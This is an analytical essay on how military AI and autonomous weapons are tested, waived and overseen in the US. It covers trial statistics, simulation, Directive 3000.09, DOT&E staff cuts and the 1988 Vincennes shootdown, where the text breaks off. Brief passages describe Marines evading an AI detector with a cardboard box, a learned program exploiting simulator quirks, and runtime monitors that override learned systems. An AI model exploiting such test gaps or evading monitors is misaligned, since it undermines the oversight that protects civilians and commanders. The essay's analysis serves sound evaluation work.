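Josh Wallin thinks live trials are far too late to start involving crews. Early work with operators is one of the main recommendations of *Safe and Effective*, his report on testing military AI (Center for a New American Security, March 2025). The test pilots who kept switching off DARPA's dogfighting program would presumably have objected to its manoeuvres sooner if the developers had asked them.

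So far, the testers have chosen the conditions. An enemy will look for the conditions in which the drone does worst, so someone has to play the enemy and choose their own tricks. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes one such test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA engineers spent several days teaching a robot to detect Marines walking around it, then challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who was disguised as a fir tree.

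An average failure rate is not much use for a weakness like this. The robot might never meet a man in a box by chance, but an enemy who knows about the box will use it every time. The people playing the enemy can prove that a weakness exists by finding one, but finding none doesn't prove the robot has none, because they may have run out of time or ideas.

The last stage begins when somebody changes the software. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), retesting depends on how the change affects the weapon's "operating states." Suppose another version of the drone searches, tracks a vehicle, waits for approval and then attacks. An update that lets it go straight from tracking to attacking when it loses its radio link adds a new path between states, and may require a new operational test of the whole system. For smaller changes, testers may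 only have to show that the critical safety features still work. This limited retesting can miss damage if the testers misjudge which parts of the system the change could have affected.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the drone chooses correctly in every one of n trials. Its failure rate may still be well above zero, because a drone that rarely fails will often get through a short test without failing. If it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

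(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all clean | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
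| 20 | about 1 in 7 | a few hours |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 days |

A drone that fails one time in eight has about a 7 percent chance of completing twenty independent demonstrations without a failure, so twenty successes are not enough to show that a drone is reliable.

Whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the drone will have a chance to fail. If a fleet of drones flies past 1,000 civilian lorries a day, it will attack about one of them every day. At 1 in 10,000, it will attack about one every ten days. A missile that only searches an empty stretch of ocean could reasonably go into service on much weaker evidence.

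A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. Even a drone that fails on average once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than the requirement, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. A programme manager who believes in the weapon therefore has a reason to prefer a short test, regardless of doctrine.

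If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, an assumption testers can easily break. Suppose a drone flies 30 routes 100 times each without failing. If its mistakes depend mostly on the route, the 3,000 flights are equivalent to only about 30 independent trials, and the bound is nearer 10% than 0.1%. An overall figure can also hide weaknesses in particular conditions. If only 60 of 3,000 varied flights took place in blowing dust, and none failed, the testers can conclude only that the drone fails in dust less than about 5% of the time.

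A crew that can veto attacks lowers the calculated rate of wrong attacks. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that the drone picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 times, and the crew stops at least nine in ten of its wrong picks. Together they make fewer than one wrong attack in 10,000. But a drone this accurate rarely makes a mistake for the crew to catch, so the testers have to plant some. If the crew catches all of 30 planted mistakes, the rule of three supports the nine-in-ten figure. Confidence in the combined figure is at least 90%, not 95%, since either estimate could be wrong. This method needs far fewer trials than the 30,000 it would take to test the combined rate directly, but it assumes that the drone's real mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones. A tractor under a camouflage net, for example, may well fool both the drone and the crew.

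Most of these trials need no live fire, because testers can leave out the warhead and score the drone's choice of target. Testing time is harder to cut, since showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes a month at 100 trials a day. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for deploying new AI models would leave just enough time if testing started on the first day and nothing went wrong.

If the developer changes the software on day 20, the first 2,000 trials tested a program that the drone no longer runs. A developer who releases an update every week never gets beyond 700 trials of any one version, and so can never show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 230. With daily updates, the lowest rate the developer can show is about 3%. Testers don't usually start again from nothing, and they shouldn't, because results from the old version are still some evidence about the new one when the change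 is small, though the rule of three can't be used to work out how much weight to give them.

### What simulation adds, and how it can mislead

Simulators are attractive because they can run 30,000 trials overnight. They also let engineers replay a failure and change one thing at a time until they find the cause. After an update, engineers can rerun all the old scenarios by morning. Schmidt and Guertin suggest that AI could coordinate automated tests across several laboratories at once, involving more systems than people could manage by hand.

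But a clean run in a simulator is evidence only about the conditions the simulator includes. Suppose that low sun on a wet road makes the drone mistake a lorry for a tank, that this happens in one of every 500 real encounters, and that nobody put wet roads in the simulator. Ten million clean runs would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 3 million, when the true rate was at least 1 in 500. About 1,500 live trials in realistic weather would have a 95% chance of turning up at least one such mistake. The number of live trials therefore limits how confident anyone can be that the simulator has left nothing important out.

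Simulator tests are even less reliable for programs that learn. A program trained in a simulator can learn behavior that works only because of a quirk in the simulator, such as a virtual tank that always casts the same shadow. If testers then use the same simulator, that behavior raises its score. Testers need a simulator that the developers did not use for training, or at least many real recordings.

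Testers usually check a simulator by using it to predict the results of live trials, then flying the trials and comparing. CNAS (2024) recommends that test plans for military AI specify when and how far testers will rely on simulation and how they will validate it. Agreement in ordinary conditions is only modestly reassuring, because a simulator can predict many easy flights correctly and still be wrong about the rare ones it was built to explore.

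Carmakers already do much of their testing virtually, but Schmidt and Guertin caution against expecting the same for weapons, because a weapon may have to work with equipment from many contractors against an enemy who adapts, whereas a car interacts with a limited number of other things. As of September 2025, they thought few military projects had used virtual models for anything that could be called operational testing. They also want people to validate the automated testing tools, and object to any "black-box algorithm" certifying a weapon without human judgment.

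### Why learned systems are harder to test

The robot that missed the Marines in the box had learned what people look like from examples of people walking, rather than from written rules about legs or boxes. In machine learning, engineers show a program many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers are mostly right. The program may behave strangely in situations unlike those examples, and its confidence may be just as high.

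President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including those "outside intended operating conditions." Three thousand clean trials on ordinary roads are evidence of reliability but little evidence of robustness, and another 3,000 on the same roads would not help show that the system is robust.

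Testers can check ordinary software against a specification, a document that describes what the program should do with each kind of input. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a tank. A description such as "has tracks and a turret" also fits a wrecked tank, and a tank behind a hedge may show neither. Much of the specification therefore has to come from examples, and any gaps in the examples become gaps in the specification. The Pentagon's directive reflects this problem in an odd division of responsibility. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for everything in an autonomous weapon except the AI, while the chief digital and AI officer has to issue guidance on what testable requirements for the AI would look like.

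Military testing developed around software that changed slowly. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force used to upgrade its battle-management software in blocks every couple of years, and each block could go through developmental tests, operational tests and a first limited fielding. He doubted that every wartime update to an AI system could go back to a central test facility, and wondered whether units might have their own qualified AI testers.

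Putting testers in front-line units is an appealing idea and would be better than no testing, but a tester there would have no time to run thousands of trials between attacks. The tester would also work for the commander who wanted the update, the kind of conflict of interest that led Congress to create the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

A drone that works well alone may still fail when it operates with other autonomous systems. In a 2023 study for the US Air Force, the National Academies called for tests to account for cascading effects when several AI systems interact across weapons, command systems and networks. Wallin's *Lessons in Learning* (CNAS, 2025) addresses part of this problem. Human pilots who have never met can rely on common training, intuition and the radio, but autonomous aircraft must be programmed in advance to coordinate with one another,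 even when they come from rival companies. Ten types of system form 45 pairs, and running 3,000 trials of each pair at 100 trials a day would take nearly four years, without testing any three types together. Wallin accepts that nobody can test every combination and that some surprises will remain.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual on developmental testing, offers some partial remedies. One is "runtime assurance", which generally means that a simpler program monitors the learned one and overrides it when it breaks a set limit. Engineers can test the simpler program much more thoroughly. On the imaginary drone, it could reliably prevent an attack outside a marked area or after a set time, but it could not confirm that a vehicle on camera was a tank, because that would take the same skill that needed checking. The manual also covers certification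 by task, so that a drone could be cleared to attack ships at sea, for example, long before it was trusted to attack vehicles on a road.

These writers broadly agree that testing has to continue throughout a system's life. The National Academies judged that the Air Force could not successfully adopt AI without much better testing, and wanted it to stop treating AI tests as separate developmental and operational phases. In *Safe and Effective*, Wallin calls for repeated, flexible tests that keep up with the technology. GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon considers modernising its tests crucial to getting equipment to troops sooner.

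Schmidt and Guertin point out that commanders hesitate to use equipment whose limits they don't know. Cutting tests can therefore delay a weapon's actual use, which gives a force in a hurry a reason to spend more on testing. Continuous testing has its own risk, because when no test is final, it becomes easy to field the weapon now and promise that the important test will come later.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

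The directive's testing rules are separate from its rules on senior approval. They cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever procurement route a programme takes and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. The Department of Defense requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. These should give sufficient confidence that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Testers also have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behaviour that nobody designed into the system.

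The directive calls for evidence in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack could do, and it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It sets no number of trials and no maximum failure rate. That is sensible for a policy that has to cover both jammers and missiles, but it also means a service could claim to have complied after 20 flights or after 20,000.

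One rule requires tests of weapons with AI to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram them with new data. For weapons that go to senior review, the reviewers must verify before fielding that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears "during future system operations." The Pentagon thus expects some faults to get past the tests and emerge in use. Given the arithmetic, that is the only sensible expectation. But an official could also use the rule to argue that a fault found later matters little.

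Besides testing, a weapon goes through two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide at the first review. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that there is a plan for realistic tests. At the second, they look at the test results, the crew's training and controls, and whether anyone will monitor the weapon for changes that could cause failures. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

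Many weapons are exempt from this review. Besides the automatic defences of bases and crewed ships, they include supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels from objects such as incoming missiles, and non-lethal devices that act against equipment without physical force. Because semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, the version of the drone that always waits for approval would not need the review, but the version that attacks by itself would. A commander who wanted to save time by removing the person from the decision would have to get specific approval first.

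Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in "cases of urgent military need." The waiver clause covers the section on senior review and the paragraph requiring the approvals, but it does not mention the section on testing. On a plain reading, the deputy secretary can waive the review but not the tests.

That protection may be weak in practice. The reviewers are the people who would notice poor tests, and DOT&E approves operational test plans only for major programmes and others it is assigned to oversee. If a small drone programme has a waiver, the service that wants the drone could be the only judge of whether it has tested the drone enough.

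It is hard to know how often the review has stopped or improved anything. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report yearly until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The primer also lists a requirement, under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, to give notice of any waiver.

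The rules described here date from January 2023, and the Pentagon had not revised them by June 2026, according to the NOTUS news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The president's order of 5 June gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue a new version of the directive. Just Security reported that the update was still pending on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The order also requires a yearly review, which CSIS notes is the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. The White House separately gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and called for a national AI test range if Congress funds it.

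## How testing is cut, waived or postponed

The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can relax them without asking Congress. The law requires less than the directive, and its main requirement applies to major programmes, which are the most expensive weapons. A service must complete an operational test of these weapons, under a plan DOT&E has approved, before moving from low-rate to full-rate production. The law often doesn't cover cheap drones and targeting software.

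Officials who want to field a system with less testing have five main routes, and they can use several at once.

| Route | Who decides | What drops out | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster procurement path | Usually the service buying the system | Many formal reviews and, in most cases, DOT&E's oversight | The service |
| Waiver | A board under the Pentagon's technology chief; for the senior review of autonomous weapons, the deputy secretary | Requirements that are not in law | Pentagon officials; Congress too, if the waiver concerns Directive 3000.09 |
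| Smaller overseer | The defence secretary | Independent checks on test plans and results | Possibly nobody, until the weapon fails |
| Production before results | The official who approves production | The chance to fix faults cheaply | DOT&E and Congress, after the service has bought many copies |
| Urgent need | Senior officials, at a field commander's request | Most of the full operational test | The officials who decide on deployment |

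### The middle tier of acquisition

Congress created the middle tier in 2015 for systems that a service can prototype or field within about five years. It exempts the services from much of the usual requirements paperwork and many reviews. They still have to test what they buy, but the middle tier is outside DOT&E's formal mandate, so the service that wants the weapon generally decides how demanding the test will be, unless DOT&E puts the programme on its oversight list.

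The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, oversees few programmes in the middle tier, a fast-track acquisition route. According to Military Times, the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programmes, yet in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. Some of the rest presumably have nothing ready to test yet. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational tests and live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a system to see whether it and its crew would survive. The officers were worried that this might happen, but did not establish that it had.

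Quick purchasing can include real tests. Owen West runs the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. In May 2026 he described the Drone Dominance programme to a House subcommittee (Rev, *Military Innovation Hearing*). The Pentagon set aside about $1.1 billion for armed drones and let companies compete for it. Military operators designed the competitions and flew the drones, often after only two hours' preparation with a new one. Many slower programmes do not let ordinary users try their equipment that early.

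Still, the first round had about 300 sorties and 25 finalists, or about 12 flights each. A drone that succeeded in all 12 could have a failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Twelve flights are enough to identify a bad drone but too few to estimate a good drone's failure rate with much precision.

### Buying first, and urgent needs

Low-rate production gives testers weapons built the way the factory will build them, and it keeps the factory from losing its workers while it waits for test results. But a manufacturer can build many weapons at this stage. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 F-35 fighters by March 2024, when the Pentagon approved full-rate production. Pilots had finished the last of the F-35's operational tests, in a simulator, only the previous September.

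When a service buys a weapon before testing it, it still runs the test, but by the time the results arrive it can do little except pay for repairs. Late results matter less for software faults, since an update can reach a thousand drones in a night, whereas a badly placed camera has to be fixed on each drone in a workshop. A developer of autonomous weapons could therefore make a better case than most for buying first, provided that the faults are found and turn out to be in the software.

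The rules for urgent needs more explicitly allow officials to deploy equipment with known faults. A commander who is losing people to a new threat can request equipment as an urgent operational need, which the Pentagon then aims to deliver within two years. Under procedures that Congress first set in 2002, DOT&E prescribes a shorter operational assessment, and the officials who decide on deployment must be told of any deficiency it finds. Congress also stipulated that a deficiency must not be the determining factor in their decision.

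Fielding a jammer before it is fully tested is sensible for a unit losing trucks to roadside bombs, because a jammer that works half the time is better than none. Doing the same with a weapon that selects its own targets is harder to defend, because its failures can kill people who were in no danger before it arrived.

### "Speed wins"

Hegseth issued the Department of War's AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He wanted an "AI-first" force and ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One, Swarm Forge, looks for new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Each project had to demonstrate something to its users within six months.

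Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth described military AI as a race. He told the chief digital and AI office to measure every project's "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" and report them monthly to the deputy secretary. The office also ranks a longer list of AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on other metrics, which cover how much people use each system and what it does for the mission. Hegseth did not ask anyone to count a system's mistakes, though a tool that often misidentified targets might score badly on mission impact.

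These metrics could lead managers to shorten testing even if no one orders them to. A manager who delays a release for two weeks of trials looks slow at the next monthly review, which does not record any accident the trials prevented.

Hegseth wanted the newest commercial AI models available to troops within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". He asked for a delivery schedule that would make this possible, which is not quite an order to put every new model into use within 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, treat it as a requirement and write that the president's memorandum of June 2026 made the one-month deadline mandatory.

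Like Schmidt and Guertin, they think such haste is self-defeating, because operators work around a model when nobody has established how it fails. They add that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of approved AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate models. If only four of those suppliers released a new model every two months, evaluators would face 24 a year, or about one every two weeks, and each evaluation would still be running when the next began.

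### Two disputed phrases

Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This wording leaves it unclear whether he saw testing as an obstacle or wanted to remove obstacles to it. Blockers to hiring are things that stop the Pentagon from hiring people, so blockers to testing would be things that stop it from testing, such as a shortage of time on test ranges. But the phrase "other policies that inhibit" implies that testing is itself one of the obstructive policies.

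The second reading seems more natural, and Hegseth's tone supports it. According to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that barriers in these areas now counted as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", and added, "we are blowing up these barriers."

US defense officials have described testing both as a barrier to remove and as a process to speed up. West told the House subcommittee that his unit was knocking down barriers including "testing and evaluation that delay technology delivery". Later in the hearing, he spoke of giving companies access to small test ranges as part of speeding up the whole system. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wanted to keep new companies from getting stuck at "qualification and testing" and to get them time on ranges. More range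 time would make testing faster and might also allow more of it.

In the memorandum's passage on speed, Hegseth told officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend. In that sense, he was telling officials to tolerate models that sometimes do the wrong thing. In office language, alignment means agreement between departments, and he would have been telling officials not to wait for everyone to sign off. He may instead have had political or ethical settings in mind, since he complained elsewhere in the memorandum about models with "ideological 'tuning'". The researchers' meaning is perhaps the most likely in a document about AI models, but the surrounding sentences, on cycle times and metrics, don't make clear which he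 meant.

However the memorandum is read, Hegseth told his subordinates to favor speed when they are unsure. Officials who hurry can cite the memorandum, while those who delay a system out of caution now have to explain why. Hegseth did not estimate the risk of delay or the risk of haste, so his ranking of the two states his priorities rather than a finding.

His sentence does not imply that he approved of weapons that hit the wrong targets. He put no figure on how imperfect a system may be, did not repeal Directive 3000.09, and could not set aside the operational tests that Congress requires. The sentence's worst flaw is arguably that it does not distinguish between a chatbot that drafts letters and a program that ranks targets, since the same ranking of risks would be reasonable for the chatbot.

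### What the board has waived

The memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under Michael, with power to waive "non-statutory requirements". Most rules on testing AI are non-statutory, including the services' own test policies and, on a plain reading of the term, the testing section of Directive 3000.09. Lawyers might dispute including the directive, because its own waiver clause does not cover the tests. But the directive is also Pentagon policy, and the board's power comes from the secretary.

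The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of what the board has waived. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, went through the strategy lesson by lesson in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) to the House hearing in May 2026. He did not mention the board, which exists largely to help his projects. Kane and Chaudhry credit the board with starting an effort that cleared away barriers "long overdue for removal." None of this shows whether it has ever waived a test, and the board might have spent the year on software security approvals and hiring forms instead.

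Congress may not hear of every waiver, because the reporting rule in the 2026 defence act (section 1061 in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*) covers waivers of Directive 3000.09 and may not cover waivers of a service's own rules. If the board waived a service's rule on testing software, outsiders might learn of it only after an accident.

Some software needs no waiver because the strictest rules never covered it. At the May hearing, Representative Sara Jacobs pointed out that the directive applies to individual weapon systems and not to platforms such as Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and rank targets. She asked Stanley why no equivalent directive existed for AI in operational decisions. He replied that long-standing policies on lethal force already covered those decisions, and that his office viewed the integration of AI "as any other technology". Those policies assign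 responsibility for a strike but do not require anyone to measure how often the software puts a school on the target list.

The orders to hurry have not always sped up the work. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

### The reorganization of DOT&E

On 27 May 2025, seven months before the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its staff. GAO counted the office's authorized civilian positions before and after:

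| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

(Press reports often give a higher starting figure, of up to 126 positions.) By January 2026 the office had recovered to about half its former size. The cyber team was almost back to full strength, but the land warfare team had only five of its former 19 positions.

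DOT&E oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. The number had ranged from 237 to 266 over the previous four years. GAO found several reasons for the drop. Some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and for some DOT&E had decided that its oversight was no longer needed. Only the last reason looks like a possible response to the staff cuts, and DOT&E may have been right that those programmes no longer needed its oversight.

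The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. DOT&E went from about three programmes per authorized civilian position to nearly four. Those figures leave out the contractors, who did much of the technical work and whose support Hegseth ended within a week. One contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, kept the raw test data, and DOT&E's staff lost access to it for about two months.

Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare. They also lost secure rooms for classified work. The office lost its senior executive deputies, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general, and action officers took over the deputies' duties on top of their own, without the rank. A general can more easily ignore bad news about a weapon from someone several steps below him.

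The action officers thought the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Faults that an independent tester would have recorded may go undocumented under a smaller DOT&E, even though the cuts don't make a drone's software any worse. A crew can't work around a fault it doesn't know about. GAO found a greater risk of this, but no case where it had happened.

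Like DOT&E, the office that the Pentagon assigned in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI is short of staff. By February 2026 it had filled three of its 10 authorized positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The Pentagon's reasons, and the critics

Hegseth gave duplication, delay and cost as his reasons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* quotes his order, in which he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" at DOT&E. He argued that these functions did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency" and affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year. The Pentagon added in a press release that the change would return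 DOT&E to its original purpose and place more trust in the services.

The complaint about duplication has some substance, since each service has its own operational test command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quotes the former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall, who called DOT&E valuable but "burdensome". He said its scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". Kendall had experienced that burden himself when he ran weapons buying for the whole Pentagon from 2012 to 2017.

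William LaPlante, who later ran Pentagon acquisition, disagreed with the cuts. The services test their own weapons, but he doubted that the Air Force's test centre had the clout to get a problem fixed. DOT&E has clout because Congress and the press read its reports. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission." He described work that the services would struggle to replace, such as designing a set of flight tests that yields useful statistics within budget and checking that the data support the conclusions.

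Supporters and critics of the cuts to the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) disagree mainly about the value of independent review. The office's main job is to judge whether the military services tested properly, which a service can't do for itself. If it had only repeated the services' tests, the cuts would save money and lose little.

Amy Henninger, the White House's nominee to lead the Pentagon's weapons testing office, told senators in 2025 that she would press for "speed and automation everywhere I possibly can", but not at the expense of live testing, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025). Automation would help with routine analysis but would do less for the gap in electronic warfare, where somebody has to know which tactics an enemy is likely to try.

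Congress has pushed back somewhat. In the defence act for 2026, it told the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. It also wanted an account, within 60 days of a spending law, of how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not delivered one by May 2026. Like the Pentagon, Congress wants both faster adoption of AI and standards for evaluating it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of which speed up adoption, while others require evaluation standards.

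### The missing reports

By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. For decades, these reports had given outsiders the testers' assessments of American weapons, programme by programme. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested in a letter dated 12 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) publicised the removal more widely at the end of the month.

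The letter cites the law that created DOT&E, which requires the director to send Congress a publicly readable version of the office's report when the original is classified or otherwise restricted. Because that clause covers what Congress receives, removing old reports from a website may not violate it, though doing so frustrates its purpose. Warren and Norcross asked what analysis had led to the decision. They also note that all the missing reports were unclassified, which makes secrecy a weak excuse for removing them.

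The withdrawal affects who finds out (the last column of the table of routes), but it did not cancel any tests. In LaPlante's account, DOT&E's influence depended on publicity: the report comes out, reporters cover it, Congress pays attention, and the service fixes the problem. Without a public report, the services have less reason to fear a bad result and so less reason to test hard. Hegseth's belief in speed may not fully explain the withdrawal. The letter's notes include a news story about DOT&E's plans to restrict what it published about weapons programmes, dated December 2021, more than three years before he took office.

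### Doctrine or cost?

The May 2025 order reads mainly as a cost-cutting document. Hegseth named a sum to be saved, complained of bureaucracy and told the testing office to keep only what the law required. The Pentagon later acknowledged to Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had been involved in the internal review. Hegseth's closest reference to a doctrine of fast decision was the phrase "operational agility", which he used about delivering equipment. Zacharias and another former official offered a plausible guess at a different motive, the wish to field the Golden Dome missile shield very quickly.

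In November 2025 Hegseth defended haste as a principle. Military Times reported that he told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money or produces something that doesn't work. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die because they lack the right equipment. The trade works if the Pentagon accepts the lost money and discards the failures, but any that reach the troops add to operational risk.

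The January memorandum comes closest to tying testing to doctrine. Most of it is about rivalry, described as a race, an arms race or a lead to defend. But Hegseth also wanted to put AI in operators' hands, collect their reactions within days, and push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt." This applies Boyd's argument about getting inside the opponent's loop to software releases instead of manoeuvres. Someone who believes that argument will see a long test before each release as lost tempo as well as an expense.

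Hegseth's officials also value fast decisions in battle. Michael (2026), in *On Science and Technology Posture*, told Congress that the strategy would embed AI in warfighting to improve "lethality and decision speed". Stanley called decision advantage essential and said Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He wrote that the question was now "not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. As evidence he gave the number of targets struck and the time saved, but no error rate.

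These documents call for both fast decisions and fast delivery of weapons, often on the same page. None of them argues that tests should be shorter because crews must decide in seconds, so the reader has to infer that connection.

The pattern of the DOT&E cuts doesn't show that a doctrine of fast decision drove them. If it had, oversight should have shrunk most for the systems that promise faster decisions. Cyber operations are among the fastest forms of warfare, but the cyber team lost one of its ten positions. The land warfare team, which covers systems such as trucks and howitzers, lost 14 of 19. On the other hand, Hegseth's reorganization abolished two directorates, one for networked, space and missile-defence systems and one for emerging technologies. Cuts driven by the doctrine would be expected to start in those areas, though some of the work probably moved to the new space and cyber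 teams.

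## The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, even though the ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, and its radar had tracked the airliner correctly from take-off.

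Central Command, which ran American forces in the region, sent Rear Admiral William Fogarty to investigate, and he reported in under four weeks. His findings appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with comments by General George Crist, the head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Aegis records what its sensors detect and many of the buttons its operators press, so Fogarty's team could check the crew's memories against the recordings.

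### What Aegis did and what it left to the crew

Aegis combines a powerful radar with computers and missiles. It can track many aircraft at once, number each track, share the tracks with other ships and guide missiles to the aircraft the crew chooses. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. The radar operators on the Vincennes could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

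The crew could set rules for the computers to apply automatically. One rule in force that day labelled a track as an assumed enemy if it was above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 knots or more. An airliner climbing at under 400 knots was far below both limits, so the crew had to identify it themselves. They worked in the combat information centre and judged aircraft by course, speed, height and radio signals.

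Captain Will Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed a map of ships and aircraft. The screens could not show an aircraft's current altitude, which someone had to read from a small display at a console. Rogers normally left this to operators, who he said were better trained to do it.

### The rules after the attack on the Stark

American warships were in the Gulf to escort Kuwaiti tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, which did not fire in its own defence, and killed 37 of its crew. The Pentagon then revised the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. According to Crowe, the revision made clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. They still had to identify an aircraft positively before attacking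 it, unless it had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent.

Local orders required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Standing orders for the Gulf, parts of which date from 1986, warned that a suicide attacker would probably seem to be flying normally until the last moment, so even an aircraft that behaved like an airliner was suspect. They also stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

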